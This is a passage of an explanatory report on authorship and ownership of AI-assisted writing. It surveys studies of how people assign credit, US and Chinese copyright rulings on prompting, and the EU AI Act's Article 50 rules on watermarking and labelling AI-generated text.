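*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) covers 33 students whose AI agents wrote both the specification and the code. The students disagreed about whether the code was theirs. Five said it reflected their ideas but did not belong to them: "The ideas are mine; the code is the agent's." Four would put a project they did not feel was theirs in their portfolio. This looks like the ghostwriter effect in a setting where claiming the work could affect whether they get a job.

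Many of the 33 students had directed the agent without looking closely at what it produced. The median student read 30% of the code before committing it, and 15 students read 20% or less. One admitted, "if it was working, I simply accepted it". Students who read more tended to feel more ownership (a correlation of 0.43). But ownership correlated slightly more strongly with approval of coding agents in general (0.50), so reading may not have been the cause.

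People seem more willing to give up ownership of code than responsibility for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt the code was less theirs as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to answer for it in a working system stayed fairly stable.

### The same help from an AI and from a colleague

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something for work with a partner, who was an AI for about half of them and a colleague for the rest. The employees decided how to share the credit for various contributions. The researchers scored their answers from −3 (the employee is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 for equal authorship.

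| What the partner did | Score and credit for an AI | Score and credit for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74, none | −2.15, acknowledgement |
| Added new ideas | −1.03, secondary author | −0.79, secondary author |
| Turned the employee's notes and ideas into prose | −0.04, equal author | 0.17, equal author |
| Wrote most of the text | 0.59, primary author | 1.19, primary author |
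| Wrote the complete text on request | 1.85, primary author | 2.47, primary author |

By this measure, Claude and the manager would be equal authors of the memo, because Claude turned the manager's outline into prose. The neighbour who typed one line about the footbridge had asked for a complete text. A score of 1.85 on the researchers' scale means that neighbour would be acknowledged but not credited as an author.

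These respondents gave at least as much credit for wording as for ideas. They considered a partner who added ideas a secondary author, and one who put the employee's ideas into words an equal author. The comparison slightly favors wording, because the first partner supplied only some of the ideas.

The employee also got some credit for asking for the text. An AI scored 2.48 when it produced a complete text unprompted and 1.85 when it did so on request. The employees gave no such credit for asking a colleague. One employee gave the person slightly more weight for writing the prompt and choosing the model. Another would never give the AI more than half the credit if a person had directed and reviewed the text, but would make the AI the primary author if nobody had reviewed it.

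For most contributions, the AI got less credit than a colleague who had done the same thing. The scale divides a fixed amount of credit, so whatever the AI lost went to the employee. This gives some support to users who call Claude a tool. But the difference was not significant for adding ideas or turning notes into prose, the contributions closest to what the users and Claude were arguing over.

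The employees judged imaginary, isolated contributions, not a long session in which a person had tried twenty versions. Nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job, which may have affected their views. The employees disagreed widely, especially about who deserved credit when the AI wrote everything.

### Credit from other people

For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit a person named Robin deserved for a helpful blog post. In the story, which participants were given in the summer of 2023, Robin skims the post and publishes it. In one version, Robin had written it manually with information from the internet. In the others, Robin had used either a standard language model or one trained on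 Robin's own earlier writing.

Using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. A programming error ruined that comparison in Singapore. With the personalised model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing the post manually. This is surprising, since Robin had done no more work on the post itself, but some participants explained that the model drew on Robin's earlier work.

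That result may encourage people who give Claude their own notes and old reports, although the study did not test pasting them into a prompt. The credit other people give a writer can also differ greatly from the writer's own sense of ownership. In the postcard experiment, half the participants had a model trained on their writing, and they felt no more ownership than the rest.

Using AI did not reduce Robin's blame when the post contained harmful disinformation. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," an American participant wrote. British participants even blamed Robin more for using AI.

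Robin behaved like the neighbour who signed the first letter Claude produced. The story includes no detailed instructions or rounds of revision, so it can't show how much credit outsiders would give someone who spent an afternoon on both.

Writers who choose the words themselves don't always get full credit either. *Generative AI helps writers seem more creative, yet less original* (O'Donnell, 2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Judges were "at least 25%" less inclined to give a writer full ownership once they knew AI had helped.

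Some of this loss would probably occur with any helper. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites a study by Formosa and colleagues in which people attributed less authorship to writers who had received more help. The drop did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI.

How people describe an AI can also affect who gets credit. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that people who saw AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently, and that calling it a tool or an agent changed how humanlike it seemed. Their study was about images, but the wording of "Claude was just the tool" might by itself sway some listeners.

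### Whether people flatter themselves

One experiment directly compared prompters' opinions of themselves with other people's opinions of them, though it too used images. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles held a competition for AI-generated pictures, with 432 participants and cash prizes. Some participants made a picture with DALL-E 3 and rated it. Others judged these pictures after seeing all the prompts and discarded versions, and about half of these judges had also made their own pictures.

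The makers rated the quality of their pictures nearly two points higher than the judges did, on a scale from 0 to 10. But judges who had made pictures themselves agreed more strongly that the makers were authors than the makers did, by 0.85 of a point on a seven-point scale. Those judges also rated other makers as authors more readily than they rated themselves. Judges who had made no pictures were closer to the makers' view, and the remaining difference was not significant.

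The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest people may realise that authorship brings liability as well as benefits. The makers may also have felt they had done too little to count as authors, since they typically generated only two pictures before choosing one.

Other research also finds people fairly modest in private about what they make with AI. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less connected to creative work they had made with AI than to work they had made alone. They also rated the AI-assisted work as less creative and felt more guilt and shame about it.

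People give themselves more credit in public, as with the signed postcards and the borrowed portfolio projects. Wei and colleagues found that people's willingness to disclose AI use often had little to do with how much pride or ownership they felt. Community norms and the fear of losing credit mattered more. Some of the customers who cancelled in August may therefore have been worried about their reputation without overestimating their own contribution.

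People can also misjudge their own contribution. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) summarises a theory by Skulmowski that AI help makes a task feel easier, which leads people to overestimate their own ability, while the AI's contribution becomes less noticeable. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) adds that users misremember which work they created with AI and which they created without it.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) criticises methods that look only at the finished text, because by then the AI may already have influenced what the person was trying to achieve. The study instead traced where each requirement came from in 638 real collaboration logs. According to the summary in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), AI may have little influence on the overall direction but a larger role in smaller decisions that users don't always recognise.

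This partly supports the users who said the direction was theirs, although the firm date in the footbridge letter was one of those smaller decisions.

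## Whether copyright law treats the prompter as author

A court can't treat an AI as an author, even though the employees surveyed by He, Houde and Weisz could make one an equal author of a memo. Countries that have considered the question so far agree that only a human can be an author, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). If no person did enough to qualify, the text usually has no author and anyone may copy it. A court therefore has to work out which parts of a text, if any, a person created. This determines who can stop others from copying those parts, which is a narrower question than who deserves credit.

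### Why instructions alone don't count

American copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for anyone to use. For example, anyone may write to the council about a footbridge, as long as they don't copy a neighbour's letter. In a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The expression needs only a little creativity to qualify for protection. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Court held that hard work cannot substitute for that creativity.

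Of the three senses of "author", copyright law's is closest to the person who chose the words. Having the idea does not by itself make someone an author under copyright law. Neither does taking responsibility for the text, although that matters to journals and under the EU's rules on editorial responsibility.

The results can seem odd by ordinary ideas of credit. If the three computer scientists wrote every sentence of the route-planning paper themselves, they are the text's authors even though an AI came up with the main ideas. The manager who thought of the four-day week did not author Claude's six paragraphs, although any creative phrases that survive from the dictated outline may still be the manager's.

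American courts drew this line in disputes between people long before they had to apply it to AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), relies on several of these older cases. In one, a woman who told a team of programmers what the software should do and how it should sort the data, but wrote no code, was not considered an author. In another, neither was a home builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

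Unlike the builder, a man who assembled some maps and directed a printing firm in detail was the author of the combined map, because the printer had only carried out "rote or mechanical transcription". For the same reason, someone who dictates a letter to a typist is its author, and someone who dictates a sentence that Claude copies word for word should be too. But most prompts to Claude are more like the builder's sketch.

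### What the Copyright Office rejects and accepts

The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. Before publishing the report, the Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI, about half of them on this question. Judges can disagree with the Office, but it decides what to register, and American owners need a registration before they can enforce their rights in court.

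The Office illustrated the problem by prompting Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with a long list of requests about style and lighting. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini also filled in the cat's breed, colouring and pose, which the prompt didn't specify, and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

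In the Office's view, revising a prompt doesn't strengthen the user's claim to authorship. It compared revision to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. Some commenters replied that a user becomes the author by deciding which version to accept. The law professor Daniel Gervais answered that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery doesn't become its author by recognising it as the right picture.

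The weakest part of this argument is that the same prompt produces a different cat the second time, since two human illustrators given the same instructions would also draw different cats. In its 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted that randomness does not itself rule out copyright, and treated it as evidence of how much the machine had decided. The details the prompt left open are better evidence, because someone or something other than the user had to decide them.

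Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person who gives detailed enough instructions should count as the author if the output reflects their original conception. The Office did not accept this view for current systems, but said it might reach a different conclusion if future systems gave users much more control.

The Office accepts several other contributions, and they matter more to most writers:

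- A person's own text stays protected where readers can still perceive it in the output. The Office mentions a story written in the first person that an AI converts to the third person.
- A person can claim a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated passages, though not the passages themselves.
- A person can claim creative changes to AI-generated text. Again the protection covers only what the person added.

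Using AI to brainstorm or make a preliminary outline does not affect the copyright in what a person then writes. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and briefly describe the human contribution.

Under these rules, many of the August complainants could claim more than the rule on prompts alone would allow. Richard Echols, who wrote the underlying material and used Claude for edits, would keep the copyright in that material. Brad Feld could claim his creative rewriting of each chapter that Phin drafts. The neighbour who typed one line about the footbridge could claim nothing in Claude's letter. The other neighbour could claim the dictated last sentence, if it was creative enough, and perhaps the arrangement of the paragraphs. The claim to the arrangement is doubtful for a one-page letter, because the Office generally won't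 register an arrangement of only two or three elements.

### Elisa Shupe's novel

The best American example for text is *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a self-published novel that Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, wrote with extensive use of ChatGPT. She applied for registration in October 2023, hoping to force the Copyright Office to change its policy on AI. "I fired a nuke at the US Copyright Office this morning," she wrote to a reporter, according to Ars Technica's *Author granted copyright over book with AI-generated text*. The Office refused the application a week later but granted a registration in April 2024, after she appealed.

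The registration was narrower than she had wanted. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, it covers only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence", not the text itself.

If another novelist copied one of ChatGPT's sentences from the book word for word, Shupe's registration would give her no claim, because ChatGPT chose and ordered the words and the sentence contains no selection or arrangement of hers. She could sue someone who sold copies of the whole novel, because those copies would include her arrangement. If someone copied a chapter, her case would depend on how much of her selection and arrangement of passages they had taken.

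Shupe may also have rewritten some sentences creatively. Copyright exists without registration, so she could own that wording even though this registration doesn't cover it. She would need evidence beyond the finished book to show which words were hers.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites, as a precedent for this split, a federal appeals court's decision about a book whose words were supposedly the work of "non-human spiritual beings". The court held that copyright could protect the human selection and arrangement of the revelations. The revelations themselves, like ChatGPT's sentences, were not protected because they had no human author.

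### Thaler and Allen

In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture produced by the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and named the machine as its sole author and himself only as its owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025.

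The case ended on 2 March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Court made no comment and that such a refusal does not set a national precedent. Thaler's question, as worded in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, was about works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The outcome therefore offers little guidance on users who claim to have made such a contribution by writing prompts.

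Jason Allen claims to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he created with the image generator Midjourney. It won an art prize at a state fair, and in September 2022 he applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register it with himself as sole author. He did not mention AI, but the Office had seen press coverage of the picture and asked how he had made it. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney gave him four images each time, and he eventually chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

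The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image that Midjourney generated. He refused and sued in 2024. He compares Midjourney to a camera and argues that artists have always been able to claim lucky accidents as their own. He relies partly on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judges said that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the result. The government replies that the slip would still have been the engraver's own work, but that Midjourney produced nearly all the expression in Allen's picture.

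Allen used an impressive number of prompts but never showed the Office their text. He thought that disclosing them could be like "explaining a magic trick". He told the Office that they covered matters such as the scene, tone, colours and composition, but it could not compare his final prompt with the picture. That weakens his claim more than any theory about machines does, because someone who says they controlled the expression through instructions ought to be able to produce the instructions.

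Allen asked the court for judgment in August 2025, with support from the law professor Edward Lee, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. In January 2026, the government asked the court to uphold the refusal. The case appears to be pending, since the timeline in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* still showed no ruling in June.

A ruling may not settle much about prompting. The court could uphold the refusal because Allen would not disclaim Midjourney's share, without deciding how detailed a prompt must be to make the prompter an author. The government argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration. Other users have accepted the limits he rejected, and the Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

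### China's courts credit the user, then ask for proof

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held in *Li v. Liu* that copyright protected an AI-generated picture and that the prompter was its author, which is the result Allen wants. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make the picture, which showed a young woman, and sued Liu for publishing it without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's report, the court reasoned that Li had put personal expression into the picture by choosing more than 150 prompts and then adjusting the result.

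According to Mondaq's *AI-Generated Content*, the court counted the whole process as intellectual work, including planning how the character would look, arranging the prompts, setting the parameters and picking the final image. The Copyright Office treats most of these steps as ideas or as choosing among results. Both accept that an author must be human, but they disagree about what counts as expression.

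Later Chinese courts have been stricter. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused protection to pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that the court ruled out copyright for images generated solely by entering prompts. According to PYMNTS, the plaintiff could not reproduce the pictures even with identical prompts and had little evidence of creative choices.

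In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a copyright claim over an AI-generated image because the plaintiff lacked complete records of how it was made (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). The plaintiff had tried to re-create the process during the lawsuit, which the court called an "after-the-fact simulation." The court said that users who claim copyright must show their creative thinking, their prompts, and how they selected and modified the results. A higher court upheld the decision, according to Schwegman's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*.

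This is a demand for evidence and doesn't overturn *Li v. Liu*. A user who directed every detail can still win in Beijing by producing the records. The Reddit user with the "countless refinements" and the neighbour who spent an afternoon on the footbridge letter would both need their chat histories.

In November 2025, a Shanghai court dismissed a claim that prompts themselves were protected by copyright. The prompts described styles and materials in conventional terms and showed no personal artistic judgment, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. The US Copyright Office considers a sufficiently creative prompt eligible for its own copyright. However, owning the copyright in a prompt would not give the user ownership of the output.

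### How far the image cases apply to text

Most of these disputes are about pictures, though Shupe's is about a novel. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, some Chinese courts found in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, that copyright could protect AI-assisted writing. The same basic rule about ideas and expression applies to text. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user asking for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user supplies the subject and the style, but the AI determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

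Users can contribute their own expression more easily to text than to images, however, because a sentence from a prompt can appear unchanged in the output. They can also edit a draft word by word without special software. A person who works closely on a text with Claude will therefore often end up with more protectable expression than someone who spends the same time prompting Midjourney.

The comparison with dice also fits writing with a chatbot less well. The U.S. Copyright Office saw no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. At each stage he could only accept the whole image or try again. The government's lawyers added that the case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit an image step by step from plain-English instructions. Chatbots already worked this way with text. When the second neighbour asked Claude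 to put the children first, Claude revised the letter but kept much of it.

This gives the neighbour more control than Allen had, but probably not enough to own Claude's sentences. In an older case that the Office cites, a producer asked an animator to change details of a film clip, and the court still did not consider the producer the clip's author. "Put the children first" is a good editorial instruction, but it leaves the paragraph's wording to Claude.

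Better models may not change this much. A model that follows instructions perfectly still has to fill in whatever they leave out, and a 40-word prompt leaves most of a 400-word letter unspecified. To control all the wording, the user would have to dictate nearly all of it.

In ordinary prompting, the more freely the model chooses the words, the stronger the watermark and the weaker the user's copyright claim tend to be. Translation is an exception. If Claude translates a researcher's Polish paper into English, the translation may well be marked, but the researcher owns the copyright in the Polish original, and anyone who copies the English version without permission would also be copying the original's structure and detail.

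The five students who claimed the ideas but not the code had already reached the lawyers' answer about code on their own. The woman who briefed the programmers was in the same position as the students.

### Owning a text without being its author

A person can own the copyright in a text that someone else wrote. Ghostwriters routinely sign their rights over to the client, who can then sell the book and sue people who copy it. An AI company's terms of service can similarly assign the user whatever rights the company has in the output.

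A ghostwriter can transfer the copyright in a letter because a human wrote it, but if Claude chose all the words and no person contributed enough expression, American law recognises no copyright for Anthropic to transfer. Thaler ran into this problem when he claimed copyright in a picture that he said a machine had authored. The Copyright Office adds that an AI cannot sign a contract, so its output can't count as a "work made for hire", the arrangement under which American law treats an employer as the author of an employee's work.

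The terms can still establish that the company won't claim the text and allow the user to publish or sell it. But they bind only the people who agreed to them, so they can't stop a stranger from copying the letter.

British law comes closer to treating the prompter as an author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a 1988 statute protects computer-generated works that have no human author for fifty years, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a work as its author. That could be the user or the company that built the model. The British government reviewed the rule in 2022 and found no case that had applied it to AI. It opened another consultation in December 2024. Even if the rule does favour users, it covers only works with no human author, so it would make users the legal authors without recognising them as the writers.

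Anthropic is right that its watermark does not affect ownership, because copyright depends on what the person contributed, which a mark does not change. In *Li v. Liu*, for example, Li had posted the picture with hashtags such as "#AI" and "#AI Drawing", according to Baker McKenzie's *China*, and the court still recognized Li as its author.

Removing a mark doesn't create any rights either. Suppose a consultant sells a client a report that Claude wrote from a short prompt, under a contract that promises to transfer the copyright. The client probably can't stop a competitor from copying Claude's paragraphs, and the consultant may have broken the contract by promising a right that never existed. Removing the watermark would only make the problem harder for the client to discover.

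## Where labelling rules draw the line between assisted and generated text

Copyright depends on the words a person contributed, while the EU's duty to mark AI text depends on what the AI did. If a manager has Claude summarise a report the manager wrote, the manager keeps the copyright in the report, but EU law still requires a mark on the summary.

That duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider, such as Anthropic, is a company that supplies an AI system. A deployer, such as a newspaper, is a person or body that uses the system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50(2) requires providers to add a software-readable mark to the text their systems generate. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell readers that a text is AI-generated, but only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public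 interest.

Each duty has an exception that some of the August complainants might hope to use, but neither exception depends on who had the ideas. The first depends on how much the AI changed what the person gave it, and the second on whether someone has checked the text and takes responsibility for it.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

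### When editing becomes generating

Article 50(2), as given in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, exempts providers from marking output where the AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing". It also exempts them where the AI does not substantially change the deployer's "input data" or the meaning of that data.

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing text for publication, for example by correcting its grammar or layout, without generating anything new. A change that materially affects the text's "meaning, style or intent" is not standard editing.

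The number of changed words is therefore only a rough guide to whether a text needs a mark. The Commission lists translation as exempt, although it replaces every word, and says a summary needs a mark even if it consists entirely of the author's own phrases. Oren Etzioni's condensed memo would need one too, although every idea in it was the user's.

The guidelines are less clear about rewriting. Their example of rewriting that needs a mark changes a text's "style, structure and meaning", but under their general definition a material change of style alone seems to be enough. If a researcher asks Claude to turn stiff English into fluent English and no finding changes, the result looks exempt under the example but not under the definition. The guidelines also exempt "minor stylistic polishing", but exactly where that ends is unclear. Richard Echols's revised documents could be exempt or could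 need a mark.

The Commission treats producing text from a prompt as generation, and standard editing as work on content that already exists. It gives no length at which a prompt starts to count as a draft. This counts against people who might argue that their long instructions were the "input data" and that Claude kept their meaning, even if the instructions contained the main points of the finished text, as the manager's outline did. Both footbridge letters would therefore fall under the marking duty, including the one that took an afternoon. The dictated last sentence wouldn't change this, because text that mixes human and AI material is also covered.

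The Commission agrees with Anthropic that a mark is not a statement about authorship. It says the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that marking systems should not process information about the creator. This restriction seems to rule out a watermark that credits the user for directing the work, so users who want that credit will usually have to add it themselves.

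The duty does not cover source code or comments that form an integral part of it. The law therefore did not require a mark on the code that Vladislav Rajtmajer delivered to clients, or on his translations.

### An exemption is not a ban

Anthropic's watermark can appear on text that the Act exempts, and some small businesses and Reddit users complained that the company had gone further than the Act requires. Edwards (2026) replies in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that an exemption for standard editing "is not the same as saying it cannot be added". Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, wrote the commentary for CREATe.

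The wording of the Act supports this. The provider's obligation "shall not apply", which relieves the provider of a duty without giving the user a right to unmarked text. A provider can therefore still mark text that is exempt.

Edwards also argues that Article 50(2) would lose nearly all its value if the law allowed marks only on entirely AI-generated text. That is probably true, but the users could ask more narrowly for Anthropic to leave out the watermark only when Claude proofreads or translates. Under the guidelines, the duty can already apply to only some of a system's output.

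That request raises practical problems. A single conversation can move from fixing commas to drafting a new ending, so Claude would have to decide when to switch the watermark on. A student could also easily remove the watermark by having Claude write an essay in French and then translate it into English, since the translation would be exempt.

The users may have a better argument in another part of Article 50(2), which requires marks to be reliable. The European Commission takes this to mean that they must accurately distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. If a translation doesn't count as AI-generated or manipulated, a detector that flags it may be making the kind of mistake this requirement is meant to prevent. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires reliability only "as far as this is technically feasible", and that its watermark can't be used to distinguish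 a translation from an essay. The argument matters less for proofreading, because a proofread text usually contains too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

### Who answers for a published text

Deployers must give readers a visible notice. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, this duty applies when the deployer has published the text, the text is meant to inform the public, and its subject is of public interest. Public interest includes politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to debate.

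Much of the writing in the August dispute would fail that test. The manager's memo is internal, the footbridge letters are private correspondence, and Brad Feld's novel is fiction. The Commission also excludes a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client on legal compliance, which means many documents like those Echols prepared would need no label. But a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision passes the test, as does a weather service's AI-generated storm warning on social media.

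The deployer can still avoid the label if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds "editorial responsibility for the publication". *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this exception.

Under the European Commission's standard for the review, someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A quick approval or a check of spelling and commas is not enough. Similarly, an AI that only corrects commas does not count as having generated the text.

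Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to easily find out who holds it and how to contact them. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

This exception fits the users' claim better than the first because it depends on someone taking responsibility for the text, but directing the writing still doesn't count towards it. A doctor who dictates every point of a public-health post, has Claude write it up and publishes it unread must label it. The same post needs no label if a colleague with the right expertise checks the facts and the clinic takes responsibility for it, even though the colleague contributed no ideas or wording.

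The exception also fits poorly with the purpose of the label. Bontcheva and colleagues write that disclosure is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. But an editor's review makes a text more trustworthy without changing its origin. The exception makes more sense if readers mainly need someone to hold to account when the text is wrong. It does little for readers like those Chris Best describes, who want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading. They could read a carefully checked AI article without learning that AI wrote it.

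### Four texts under Article 50

The two exceptions work independently, so a text can need a watermark but no label, or possibly a label but no watermark.

| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A student's essay, corrected for grammar by Claude | No | No |
| A charity's report on river pollution, translated by Claude and published | No | Probably, unless someone reviews the translation |
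| A news article drafted by Claude and checked by an editor | Yes | No, if the publisher takes responsibility |
| A clinic's post on measles, written by Claude and published unread | Yes | Yes |

Neither rule requires the student's essay to be marked or labelled as long as Claude only corrects the grammar. If Claude reorganises the argument, Anthropic has to mark the result, but the student still doesn't have to publicly label an essay that only a teacher will read. Article 50 doesn't affect the university's rules, which may require the student to disclose even the grammar check.

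The guidelines appear inconsistent on the translated report. The European Commission says providers don't need to mark translations because they alter the text too little. Yet its examples of text that needs no label because someone has reviewed it include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article. That example would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label. The charity would be wise to have someone who reads both languages check the report, or to label it.

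The news article is the clearest case where the law doesn't depend on who had the ideas. Claude could have suggested the angle, chosen the order of the facts and written every paragraph, and the newspaper could still publish the article without telling readers, provided an editor had properly examined the substance. Anthropic would still have to watermark the text Claude produced. If the editor then rewrote most of it, the watermark might no longer be detectable, but Anthropic would have met its obligation.

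A clinic can't use that watermark in place of a label for its measles post. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the Commission has ruled this out for deepfakes, and the firm expects the same principle to apply to text. The Code of Practice exempts text under 200 tokens from the watermark, but a 100-word post about measles still needs a label if it informs the public. A parent who posts the same words on a personal account, outside any professional activity, is not a deployer and has no duty to label them.

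### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 gives little detail on how to mark or label content. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, provides methods for providers in Section 1 and for deployers in Section 2. The Commission stresses that signing the code is voluntary but that the duties in Article 50 are legally binding.

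According to Wilson Sonsini, another American law firm, companies that sign the Code are presumed to comply, while those that choose other methods have to show that their methods are equally good. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

For most files, providers that sign the Code must use both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code (Bontcheva et al.) lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts for as long as the results remain less reliable and could mislead people, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI could keep theirs from most users. Detectors may also report how much of a text the AI generated or changed, and where. That would interest people who had used AI only to revise a draft, though a text watermark is poorly suited to measuring it.

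The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, required deployers to classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The second draft, in March, dropped the classification. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* criticised this change for leaving open when content becomes AI-generated and its publisher has to say so. The guidelines now give examples that partly answer this question, but the Code never restored the two categories.

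Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes three EU icons that publishers can use: one for fully AI-generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic one that can link to more detail. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons much better when they included a word such as "modified". Publishers may also label only the part of a text that AI generated or changed, so a consultant could label three AI-written pages in a report and leave the other twenty unlabelled. This comes close to the detailed credit that iA recommends, but deployers don't have to provide it.

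Deployers that rely on human review must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe how their reviews work. Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures. Freshfields points out that deployers need not record the review of each text. This keeps the paperwork manageable for a newsroom that publishes hundreds of articles a day, but it may leave little evidence that an editor read a particular one. Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to make sure they can point to the review if asked.

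### Who signed which section

Anthropic signed Section 1 as a provider of both AI models and AI systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. At that point, Section 1 had 82 signatories and Section 2 had 152. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 103 for Section 1 and 219 for Section 2. These signatures came from 266 organisations, so 56 had signed both sections.

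Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed the providers' section. Amazon and xAI, the developer of Grok, were not on the November list, but the law still applies to them if they supply generative AI in the EU.

A more varied group signed the deployers' section, including the jeweller Bulgari, the energy company Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Lufthansa signed both sections. Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign the deployers' section, so their commitments under the Code cover marking and detecting AI output, but not labelling text they publish themselves.

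### The deadlines in August and December

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Deployers had to label new publications from that date, including text generated earlier, and providers had to mark the output of any system they launched from then on. The labelling rule does not cover text published before the deadline.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the AI Act, gave providers of older systems four more months to add marks, until 2 December.

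When the grace period expired in December as planned, Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers now risked fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a publisher with an annual turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000 for failing to label a text.

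Some earlier Chinese reports put the maximum fine at 7%. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) explains that this figure applies to the Act's prohibitions, including a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect the same day.

Enforcement was only starting. 凤凰网 reports that Poland's new AI office opened on 28 October as the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement body. It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. The Polish office is unlikely to police Claude's watermark because, according to the European Commission, the EU's own AI Office supervises marking when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, as Anthropic does with the Claude app. National authorities will matter more to newspapers and other deployers. Anyone who suspects a violation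 can complain to a national authority.

The common technical standards were unfinished at the deadline. Providers that signed the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, a teacher with access to several detectors may have to check an essay with each one.

### China, California and Amazon

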